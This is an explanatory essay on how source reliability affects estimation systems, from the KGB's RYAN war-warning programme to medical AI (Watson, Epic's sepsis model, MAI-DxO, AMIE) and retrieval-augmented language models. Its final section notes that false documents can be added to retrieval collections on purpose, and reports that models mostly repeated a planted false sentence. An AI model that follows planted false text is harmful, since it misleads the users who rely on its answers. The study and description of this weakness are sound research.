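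2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

With three pairs of sources there are three such equations, and dividing the product of two by the third gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If the sources do better than chance, source 1 is therefore right 90% of the time. The same method, which doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, gives 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3.

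The method goes badly wrong if two sources copy each other. Suppose source 1 is still right 90% of the time, while sources 2 and 3 always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. Source 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The formula then estimates source 1's accuracy at 66% and the other two sources' at 100%. A system that used these estimates to decide which sources to trust would fully trust the two less accurate ones.

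People may also change their behaviour once they know how the system treats them. An official who learns that it cuts his estimates by 10% can report 111 to get about 100. The correction was accurate when it was calculated, but is no longer accurate once he adapts.

### A score for the balance of power

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. The programme, called RYAN after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", had most of these problems. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers in May 1981 that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. KGB stations abroad received orders that November to look for signs of one.

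RYAN was the KGB's name for both a computer model of the balance of power and a list of warning signs for intelligence officers. The fullest description of the model is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review for the White House that stayed secret until 2015. The model reportedly used 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data with help from economists and military experts. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

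| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month.

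The large number of elements would have made the score seem more reliable than it was. If all 40,000 had equal weight and each was wrong by a random 50%, the errors would nearly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of 50%/√40,000, or 0.25%. But a systematic error would not cancel, and one of only 11% could have closed the gap between the score of 45 and the critical threshold of 40. An obvious possible source of such an error is that the elements reportedly reflected whatever Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Nobody outside the programme can say whether this raised or lowered the Soviet score, because the Board did not know what the individual elements were.

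The inference from a low score to a likely attack was weaker still. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model measured strength, not intentions, so it could not test that assumption. There was some evidence against it, since the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

The model may have been roughly right about Soviet strength. The Board cites American simulations in which, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. The model could therefore have measured Soviet weakness accurately and still produced a false warning of war.

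A partly censored passage of the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of a score below 40, but it does not show that such a score would have automatically triggered an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and said the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking was unclear.

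### 292 signs of war

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German files to describe the KGB's list of warning signs, which eventually had 292 entries. They covered politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to monitor activity in the White House car park and the state of blood banks, and to watch for the mass slaughter of cattle. Some entries seem to have come from imagining how the Soviet bloc itself would prepare for war.

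The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, did much of the watching. Its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) put the ministry's coverage at 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77%, "though to varying degree". That figure makes the coverage look better than it was, because it counts all indicators equally, whether they concern a car park or a missile silo. The Stasi still needed better coverage of Western political and military leaders, and had no reliable means of monitoring the other side's strategic nuclear forces.

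An indicator is useful only if it is more likely to appear before an attack than at other times. Some of the indicators that the Stasi proposed adding in the same report would probably fail this test. One was an increase in Western spying on the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Another was an effort by the West to keep its spying at the usual level when other events should have increased it. An officer with both on his list could report a warning sign whether or not Western spying increased.

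Long lists of indicators also produce false alarms by chance. Suppose each of the 226 covered indicators has a 5% chance of looking abnormal in an ordinary month, independently of the rest. About 11 will look abnormal in a typical month, and about one month in 100,000 will have none. An analyst needs to know this baseline to interpret a month with 11 abnormal indicators.

Both services understood this to some extent. The Stasi report calls it a proven axiom that staff can judge unusual events only against a continuously observed normal situation. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, records a similar concern from KGB general Lev Shapkin, who warned against being deceived by the large number of indicators and wanted to keep only those essential to an attack. He also noted that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so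 a real attack might trigger few of the indicators.

In his part of the study by Schaefer and colleagues, Fischer finds no sign that the KGB or the Stasi ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, and no known threshold number that would have meant an attack was coming. In 1986 the Stasi was still planning to work out which indicators mattered most. By then, according to Wolf's note, the KGB had assigned 300 posts to the programme, 50 of them in a division set up in July 1984.

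### Alarming reports on request

Oleg Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. In his account, which Schaefer and colleagues quote, the programme required officers abroad to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. The reports alarmed headquarters in Moscow, which then demanded more. He called this a "vicious circle".

The orders made it hard to report nothing. A telegram of February 1983 gave the London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, including watching key decision-makers and their workplaces. By that October, according to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), some KGB officers abroad, including those in Bonn, had to report every two weeks.

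Pressure of this kind makes an alarming report weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose an honest officer would send one 90% of the time before an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. The report is then 9 times as likely before an attack, so if the chance of an attack was 1% beforehand, the report raises it to about 8%. Now suppose half the officers send alarming reports whatever they see, because Moscow expects it. Moscow would receive an alarming report from a given officer 95% of the time before an attack and 55% of the time otherwise. The report is now only 1.7 times as likely before an attack, and it raises the chance of one from 1% to 1.7%. If every officer gave in to the pressure, the reports would carry no information.

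If headquarters ignored the pressure it was applying and treated alarming reports from two capitals as honest, it would put the chance of an attack at 45%, when the correct figure was about 3%. This differs from the copied reports discussed earlier because the two officers could agree without seeing each other's work. Both were responding to the same order, so their agreement partly reflected what Moscow had asked for.

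Moscow could have weakened the feedback loop by accepting reports that nothing had changed, and by asking officers to separate what they had seen from what they thought it meant. Headquarters would then have received the officers' doubts along with the signs they reported.

Wolf's note says that the KGB did not give field units the list of indicators itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate. The precaution was sensible because an officer who has the list can easily send its wording back as a finding. The KGB also planned to remove anything that could identify a source before raw intelligence reached the staff who maintained the indicators. This was a reasonable way to protect agents, but unless code numbers replaced names, those staff would not have known whether five reports came from five agents or from one, or which agents had been wrong before.

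The evidence for the vicious circle comes mainly from Gordievsky, and other evidence suggests the programme was more routine. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, recalled regular reports that one country or another was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. The surviving monthly summaries, from 1986 to 1989, calmly describe a NATO nuclear exercise as a simulation. But they date from a less tense period, and historians have not found one from November 1983. Gordievsky's account is plausible for the early years, when Moscow was pressing hardest, but nobody can say how many of the reports were exaggerated.

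### Whether RYAN frightened Soviet leaders

Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It took place six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert during the exercise. The Board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the Board's review as the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. Fischer also judged the Soviet fears genuine and cited a former KGB officer who wrote that information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

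In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983 and could not have brought anyone close to launching a first strike. He traces the supposed link between RYAN and the Able Archer 83 exercise to Gordievsky's recollections in several books. Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention the exercise, although many describe the shooting down of the Korean airliner that September as a grave crisis. Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

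The East German files support Miles's account of the state of the warning system. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that nobody had yet made central decisions about RYAN. The KGB's ideas for it filled seven binders. This is strong evidence because it comes from a statement made at the time by the man in charge.

It is weaker evidence about the computer model, which the Board says had been running since 1979, and offers little evidence about fears with other causes, such as the American missiles due to arrive in West Germany. Kryuchkov's description of an unfinished programme is also compatible with alarming reports from stations that already had orders. Most likely, Soviet leaders were seriously worried about American intentions and RYAN added somewhat to the worry, but it did not bring them to the point of attacking. Fischer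 has moved towards this view. In the later study with Schaefer and colleagues, he wrote that the stark tone of the KGB's cables had mesmerised most commentators, himself above all, and that the Soviets had been nervous without "shaking in their boots".

Many people who worked on RYAN had doubts about it. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called such war games a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Miles quotes Gordievsky as saying Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously. He also cites Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, who pointed out that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. Zagladin thought the Soviet government should be as wary of its own scientists' systems.

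Wolf's 1984 note also contains a warning that, in Soviet experience, plans for computer systems might never be carried out. Jones and Miles both read this as East German scepticism about Soviet computing. But the warning appears in a summary of Shapkin's advice to the East Germans, so it was more probably the KGB's doubt about its own record.

The leaders could have been alarmed despite these doubts. An officer who sends an alarming report he does not believe passes on the alarm and keeps the doubt to himself, much as Henderson and Jablonsky did. Wolf thought the work was a waste of time but still built a round-the-clock centre for it. The leaders may have found a number from a computer especially convincing because, as the Board points out, almost all of them had trained as engineers.

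### The same faults in Washington

In two 1984 intelligence estimates, American analysts said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised the analysts for explaining away facts that did not fit. Double agents had revealed that Warsaw Pact spies were changing their targets in response to their leaders' fears, but nobody linked this information to the main list of indicators in the American warning system. The 2019 note about Minab was left unlinked in the same way.

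One change to the record was deliberate. According to Jones and colleagues, the State Department asked for a version of an estimate that it could share with NATO allies. This version left out every mention of Able Archer 83 and the Soviet response, which had prompted the estimate. Allied officials who read only that version could not have known what was missing.

The Board recommended that analysts give each plausible explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts thought Soviet talk of war was 80% likely to be propaganda and 20% likely to reflect real fear, and that ignoring real fear would do ten times as much harm as taking propaganda seriously. The expected harm would be 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ignoring the talk and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for taking it seriously. The United States should then have been careful with its military exercises,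 even while believing that the talk was probably propaganda.

This method suits precautions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as changing the plan for an exercise. It would have helped a Soviet leader much less in deciding whether to strike first based on a doubtful warning, because acting on a false warning would also have led to nuclear war.

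## Medical systems built on expert-made examples and clinicians' records

Doctors' opinions get into the data that medical software uses, even though most doctors, unlike the KGB officers who worked for RYAN, have no reason to exaggerate what they report. Developers train the software on examples with answers attached, such as past cases with the treatment an expert would choose, and it learns to reproduce those answers. When a hospital uses the software, the software reads records in which doctors and nurses have entered what they noticed, which tests they thought worth ordering and which drugs they gave.

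Doctors' opinions in the records cause a subtler problem than bad examples do. A program can appear to predict an illness when it has only picked up signs that a doctor already suspected the illness.

### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that suggested cancer treatments. Specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, trained it with example cases and the treatments they preferred. Researchers in several Asian countries published studies of how it performed there. IBM sold the data and software of its Watson Health division in 2022.

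For each patient, Watson sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended", as Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, explain. The studies mostly measured concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson's suggestions matched the choice of the hospital's own specialists. A match usually meant that the specialists' choice was in either of the first two groups. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, found nine such studies with 2,463 patients. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives these rates:

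| | Breast | Lung | Colon | Rectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% | 92.7% |
| Thailand, past cases | 70% | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports that Watson and specialists at a Shanghai hospital agreed on treatment for 91% of 250 patients, but for only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer.

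Agreement is more likely when a treatment in either of two groups counts as a match. If a patient has six possible treatments and Watson puts one under "Recommended" and two under "For consideration", a team that chose at random would agree with it half the time. The actual agreement rates are well above that, so Watson had clearly learned something about standard cancer care.

Some disagreements had little to do with medical knowledge. Those in China arose mainly from economic constraints, and those in Thailand often arose because regional guidelines differed. A drug that a New York specialist prefers may be a poor recommendation for a patient who can't afford it. If all the trainers share a preference that doesn't suit patients elsewhere, they introduce a systematic error, and adding more cases from the same hospital would repeat it.

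High agreement with clinicians limits how bad a program's recommendations can be. Suppose Watson and a team of clinicians each name one treatment per patient, the team's choice is suitable for 90% of patients, and the two agree on 91%. Watson's choice must then be suitable for between 81% and 99% of patients, because the results can differ only for the 9% on whom they disagree. An agreement study cannot show where in that range Watson falls.

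Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence that Watson helped anyone. When the doctors would have chosen the same treatment, following Watson changed nothing. Among the Shanghai patients, only the 9% for whom Watson and the doctors disagreed, about 22 people, could have benefited. To find out which treatment was better for them, researchers would have to compare how patients fared, ideally after choosing at random between Watson's recommendation and the doctors'.

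Watson might have been more useful in hospitals with no cancer specialists, where matching an expert team on 91% of patients could be a large improvement. Testing this would have required comparing patients' outcomes in such hospitals with and without Watson. The comparisons with expert teams were only a first step, since they tested whether Watson could imitate those teams.

### The Epic sepsis model

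Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record software that many US hospitals use, released a model to predict it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression. This means that it adds up weighted inputs:

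log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated risk, the x's are facts from the patient's record, and the b's are weights that Epic fitted to past patients. "Penalised" means the fitting method favours small weights, which makes the model less likely to learn coincidences.

One of the inputs was antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so this input partly records a diagnosis. A case might run as follows:

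1. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a culture to look for bacteria and starts antibiotics.
2. At 10:15 the model recalculates its score, and the antibiotics push it over the alert level.
3. At 12:00 the patient's organs have deteriorated enough to meet the formal definition of sepsis.

An evaluator who compares the alert with the time in step 3 will conclude that the model gave an hour and 45 minutes of warning, but the doctor already knew at 10:00 and learned nothing from the alert.

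A doctor's suspicion is a bad input for a model meant to alert that same doctor. It is still good evidence, and a model that estimates how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need tomorrow should probably use it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in JAMA Internal Medicine, using 38,455 stays at their hospital. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

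It therefore caught 843 patients, about one for every eight alerts. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of them, about one for every 38 alerts.

Results elsewhere varied so widely that one hospital's result was a poor guide to another's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, the low end being slightly worse than chance.

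### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using the scores the software produced during ordinary care. To account for doctors who already suspected sepsis, they ran one analysis that counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, since these orders are signs of that suspicion.

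| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| The same, before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert level that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

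This is a real improvement on the old model, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. The small drop from the first row to the second suggests that the new model does much more than repeat what doctors already suspect. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication, procedures and nurses' assessments among its inputs, so the model still depends partly on clinicians' judgement. A doctor may also suspect sepsis for a while before ordering anything, and a record of orders wouldn't show that.

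A score of 20 would be above the alert level at Michigan but well below the levels at the other three, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

The last row concerns a missing input, the blood count. The model is unreliable without one in the first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get it. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no result. At Michigan, this left 69.9% of cases. The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all cases. The area under the curve, 0.82, doesn't account for the excluded cases.

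False alarms remain common. Staff must look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one case within the next 12 hours, or 4 to 8 to find one over the whole hospital stay. The first figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now, and the second to someone drawing up a list of patients to watch.

Clinicians' judgement also affects the evaluation's answer key. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, doctors recognise and treat 90, and the model flags 6 of the other 10. If staff ignore those six alerts, the evaluation will count them as false alarms, although they were the model's most valuable alerts. Conversely, an alert may be counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, even if the patient's organs were failing for another reason.

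Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new model arrived, which makes the second problem less worrying. They did not study whether the model saved lives. A model with many false alarms can still be useful, and they cite a 2022 randomised trial in which emergency patients got antibiotics sooner when a sepsis warning system alerted both doctors and pharmacists.

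Hospitals have been slow to replace the old model. By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Label errors occur in test sets as well as in training sets, and there they can make a right answer count as wrong.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for such errors. The researchers used a method called confident learning, which in outline works like this:

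1. Train a model on part of the data and have it estimate the probability of each label for the examples it has not seen. Rotate the parts until every example has estimates.
2. For each label, calculate the model's average confidence on the examples that carry it.
3. Flag an example if the model's confidence in some other label exceeds the average for that label.
4. Ask people to look at the flagged examples and decide which label is right.

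They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because people can confirm only the errors that the method flags. The method is also better at finding scattered errors than systematic ones. If a hospital always records one disease under the code for another, the model will learn the wrong code and the method won't flag those labels.

The ten sets held general material such as photographs and text, so the 3.3% is not an estimate for medicine. Medical labels could well be worse, because deciding whether a patient had sepsis is harder than telling a cat from a dog.

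Wrong labels usually lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stays the same. But they can reverse the ranking when one model repeats the labels' mistakes more often than another. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 40 of the labels are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label on the 960 correctly labelled cases | 880 | 860 |
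| Matches the label on the 40 mislabelled cases | 6 | 32 |
| Official score | 886 (88.6%) | 892 (89.2%) |
| Truly right on the 40 mislabelled cases | 34 | 8 |
| True score | 914 (91.4%) | 868 (86.8%) |

Model B scores higher on the official test but is actually 4.6 points worse than Model A. It may have learned the labelling mistakes from training labels that came from the same clerks or hospital. B wins the test because it leads by 26 on the 40 mislabelled cases, which outweighs A's lead of 20 on the rest. If A had led by more than 40 on the rest, errors in 40 labels could not have reversed the ranking, so close rankings are less reliable.

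Correcting the labels in the ten real test sets did not change how the models ranked. But when the researchers removed correctly labelled images, so that mislabelled ones made up more of the test, a smaller image model scored higher on the corrected labels than a larger one, which had been better at reproducing the errors.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal Science. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the hard set had 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the emergency set had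 325, and the doctors could consult reference works.

The doctors were generalists working alone, although in practice such hard cases usually go to specialists or teams. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) barred 21 doctors from using any references, and the doctors got 20% right. Much of the rise to 36% probably came from lifting that ban, but a 47-point lead is far too large for reference books to explain.

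MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another of whom objects to expensive tests. Most of its accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases by itself. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests by around $3,000 a case. On the emergency cases, it did not significantly change accuracy or test costs.

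Earlier tests of medical AI often gave the model the whole case at once. In this one, the system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. Another language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases a finding only when the system asks the right question or orders the right test. This tests skills that a multiple-choice exam misses, such as choosing what to find out next and when to stop.

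A real patient is less likely than the gatekeeper to give a usable answer. Nori and colleagues describe a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO's panel asked about this early, was told he had drunk it, and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. Without the panel, the same underlying model identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered brain scans and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. Asking was clearly right, but a real patient might have denied drinking sanitiser or been too confused to answer. The gatekeeper replied from a file written after someone had found out.

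As a rough illustration, suppose a system is right 83% of the time when it gets the decisive answer and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If one patient in five forgets the answer, conceals it or misunderstands the question, the system's accuracy falls to 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 72%. Doctors would lose accuracy too, but in person they can notice that a patient hesitates, smells of alcohol or winces when touched. In the simulation, neither the doctors nor the system could use such signs unless someone had already written them down.

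The files also contain only the tests that the original doctors ordered. At first the gatekeeper returned "Not Available" for any other test, but this showed that the question departed from the original workup. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. They could not check whether an invented result was true, because nobody had done the test.

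The hard set included no healthy people or patients with harmless complaints, so a system that named a serious disease every time would not have scored any worse for it. Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure false alarms. The false alarm rate is one of the main things a doctor would want to know in an ordinary clinic, where most headaches are harmless.

The emergency cases are closer to daily practice. They come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston between 2011 and 2019. But Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that Microsoft's set includes only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. It leaves out most of the people an emergency doctor examines and sends home, and the cases nobody solved.

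Libnanews also reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. This is far above the 3.3% rate in general test sets, although some of the corrections may have been small. The invented findings could make a wrong reference diagnosis more harmful. In the 2025 version, the gatekeeper could see the final diagnosis and made up results to fit the case, so it might have created false evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

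Even with errors on this scale, MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors in Microsoft's result is almost certainly real for cases like these, though its exact size is less certain. Suppose 18% of the diagnoses used for scoring were wrong, MAI-DxO repeated every one of them, and the doctors gave the true diagnosis in those cases. MAI-DxO's real accuracy would then be 62% and the doctors' 65%. Reversing the ranking would require roughly this combination, which is very unlikely.

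### Real records and live patients

Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI reasoning model on records from actual emergency visits. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the model was given only what was in the record at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission, and did better overall than two experienced physicians. In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the medical team suspected the medicine wasn't working. The model correctly suggested that the cause was the patient's lupus, which was in the recorded history.

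This is stronger evidence than a case report because nobody had cleaned up the records. The model still depended on someone having recorded the lupus. It worked from text alone, and its answers did not affect anyone's care. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Such records are longer and have had more time to accumulate outdated entries.

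Google has tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with patients awaiting urgent primary care appointments at Beth Israel. The patients described their symptoms to AMIE in writing, and it suggested possible diagnoses. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that 98 patients completed both the chat and the appointment between April and November 2025. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they noted one statement that AMIE had invented and had to clarify something in five cases.

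None of the 98 conversations was stopped, which is reassuring, but the risk could still be fairly high. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, 98 in a row would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time (0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05). The clinic also excluded emergencies, and Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that the study left out known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints.

According to Libnanews, the final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and among its first seven in 90%. The 56% is much lower than MAI-DxO's 80%, but the two are hard to compare because AMIE had neither the full medical record nor a physical examination, and everyday complaints often have no definite diagnosis. Doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than AMIE did.

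Doctors had read AMIE's report before at least 44 of the appointments, and in 25 cases they thought the conversation might have changed their approach. That is encouraging if the aim is to help doctors, but it makes the diagnostic scores harder to trust. A doctor who has seen AMIE's list may be more likely to choose a diagnosis from it, much as a sepsis alert can lead to the orders that confirm it.

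Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel with consenting patients, who will use it alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its conclusions with those of independent physicians. If those physicians examine the patients themselves without first seeing the system's output, the comparison will avoid this problem and show how much accuracy MAI-DxO loses when it has to get its answers from a patient.

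## Language models that rely on retrieved documents and other agents

MAI-DxO had to request every finding about its patients. Many systems built on language models also look up general knowledge, such as treatment guidelines, before they answer. Fetching documents or records for a language model to use in its answer is called retrieval. Retrieval can cover changes since the model's training ended, but the answer then depends on a collection of documents that somebody has to choose and keep up to date.

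### From a document to an answer

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a typical system, which works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into short chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cardiology collection held 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus statements. Each chunk had at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and overlapped its neighbours by 20%.
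2. When a question arrives, the program converts it into a vector too and selects the chunks with the most similar vectors. In the cardiology system, the language model first reworded the question to improve the search.
3. The program places the selected chunks before the model, together with the question and some instructions.
4. The model writes an answer, using both the chunks and what it learned in training.

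The program in *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* also gives the model its earlier answers from the same session, so a mistake in one answer can become an input to the next.

Programs commonly measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The score does not depend on whether the chunk is true or still valid. An old guideline and its replacement discuss the same disease in much the same words, so they tend to get similar scores. The cardiology documents dated from 2012 to 2024 and came from both American and European societies, so some may have contradicted each other.

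| Fault | How it enters | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | The collection lacks it, or the program selects other chunks | Related text without the answer |
| Outdated document | Nobody removed the old edition or marked it as replaced | Advice that used to be correct |
| Retracted study | The collection holds the study but not the retraction notice | What looks like an ordinary study |
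| False document | Someone adds it by mistake or on purpose | A confident claim with no sign of trouble |

Splitting the documents can also cause errors, for instance by separating a dose from the warning that follows it. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* lists the splitting method and the quality of the collection among the reasons retrieval alone doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

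Language models are worst at selecting documents when the person asking knows least about the problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,200 test cases built from a reference work for clinicians. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing up to five documents from a list of 354 titles, included the right one in 97.3% of the cases about treatment, where the disease was usually known, but in only 56.1% of those about diagnosis. All seven models in the study also did worse when given the full text of the right document, which included advice for patients in other circumstances, than when given a short relevant excerpt.

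### When retrieval helps

Retrieval often makes answers more accurate. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, it raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 on 488 medical questions from 52% to 66%. The benchmark's developers warn that they knew what kinds of question the test contained and could choose documents to suit them. An ordinary hospital's collection may therefore improve accuracy less.

Retrieval helps most where the model's own knowledge is limited or out of date. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' ordinary cases, web search raised the share of answers that followed the guidelines by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In cases where the guidance had recently changed, it added 4.6 points, and giving the model the updated guideline directly added 15.0, from 70.9%. Web search also helped with guidance from outside the United States but not with American guidance, which the models apparently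 already knew well.

Retrieval can make answers slightly worse when the collection lacks the needed information. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that adding guidelines lowered two models' scores a little. In many cases, the responses stated that the excerpts lacked the information, then either gave no answer or relied on general knowledge. After the researchers removed those questions, retrieval improved one small model's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones.

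### When the document contradicts the model

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each model saw one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. In a second version, the model gave its own answer before seeing the sentence. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

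| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

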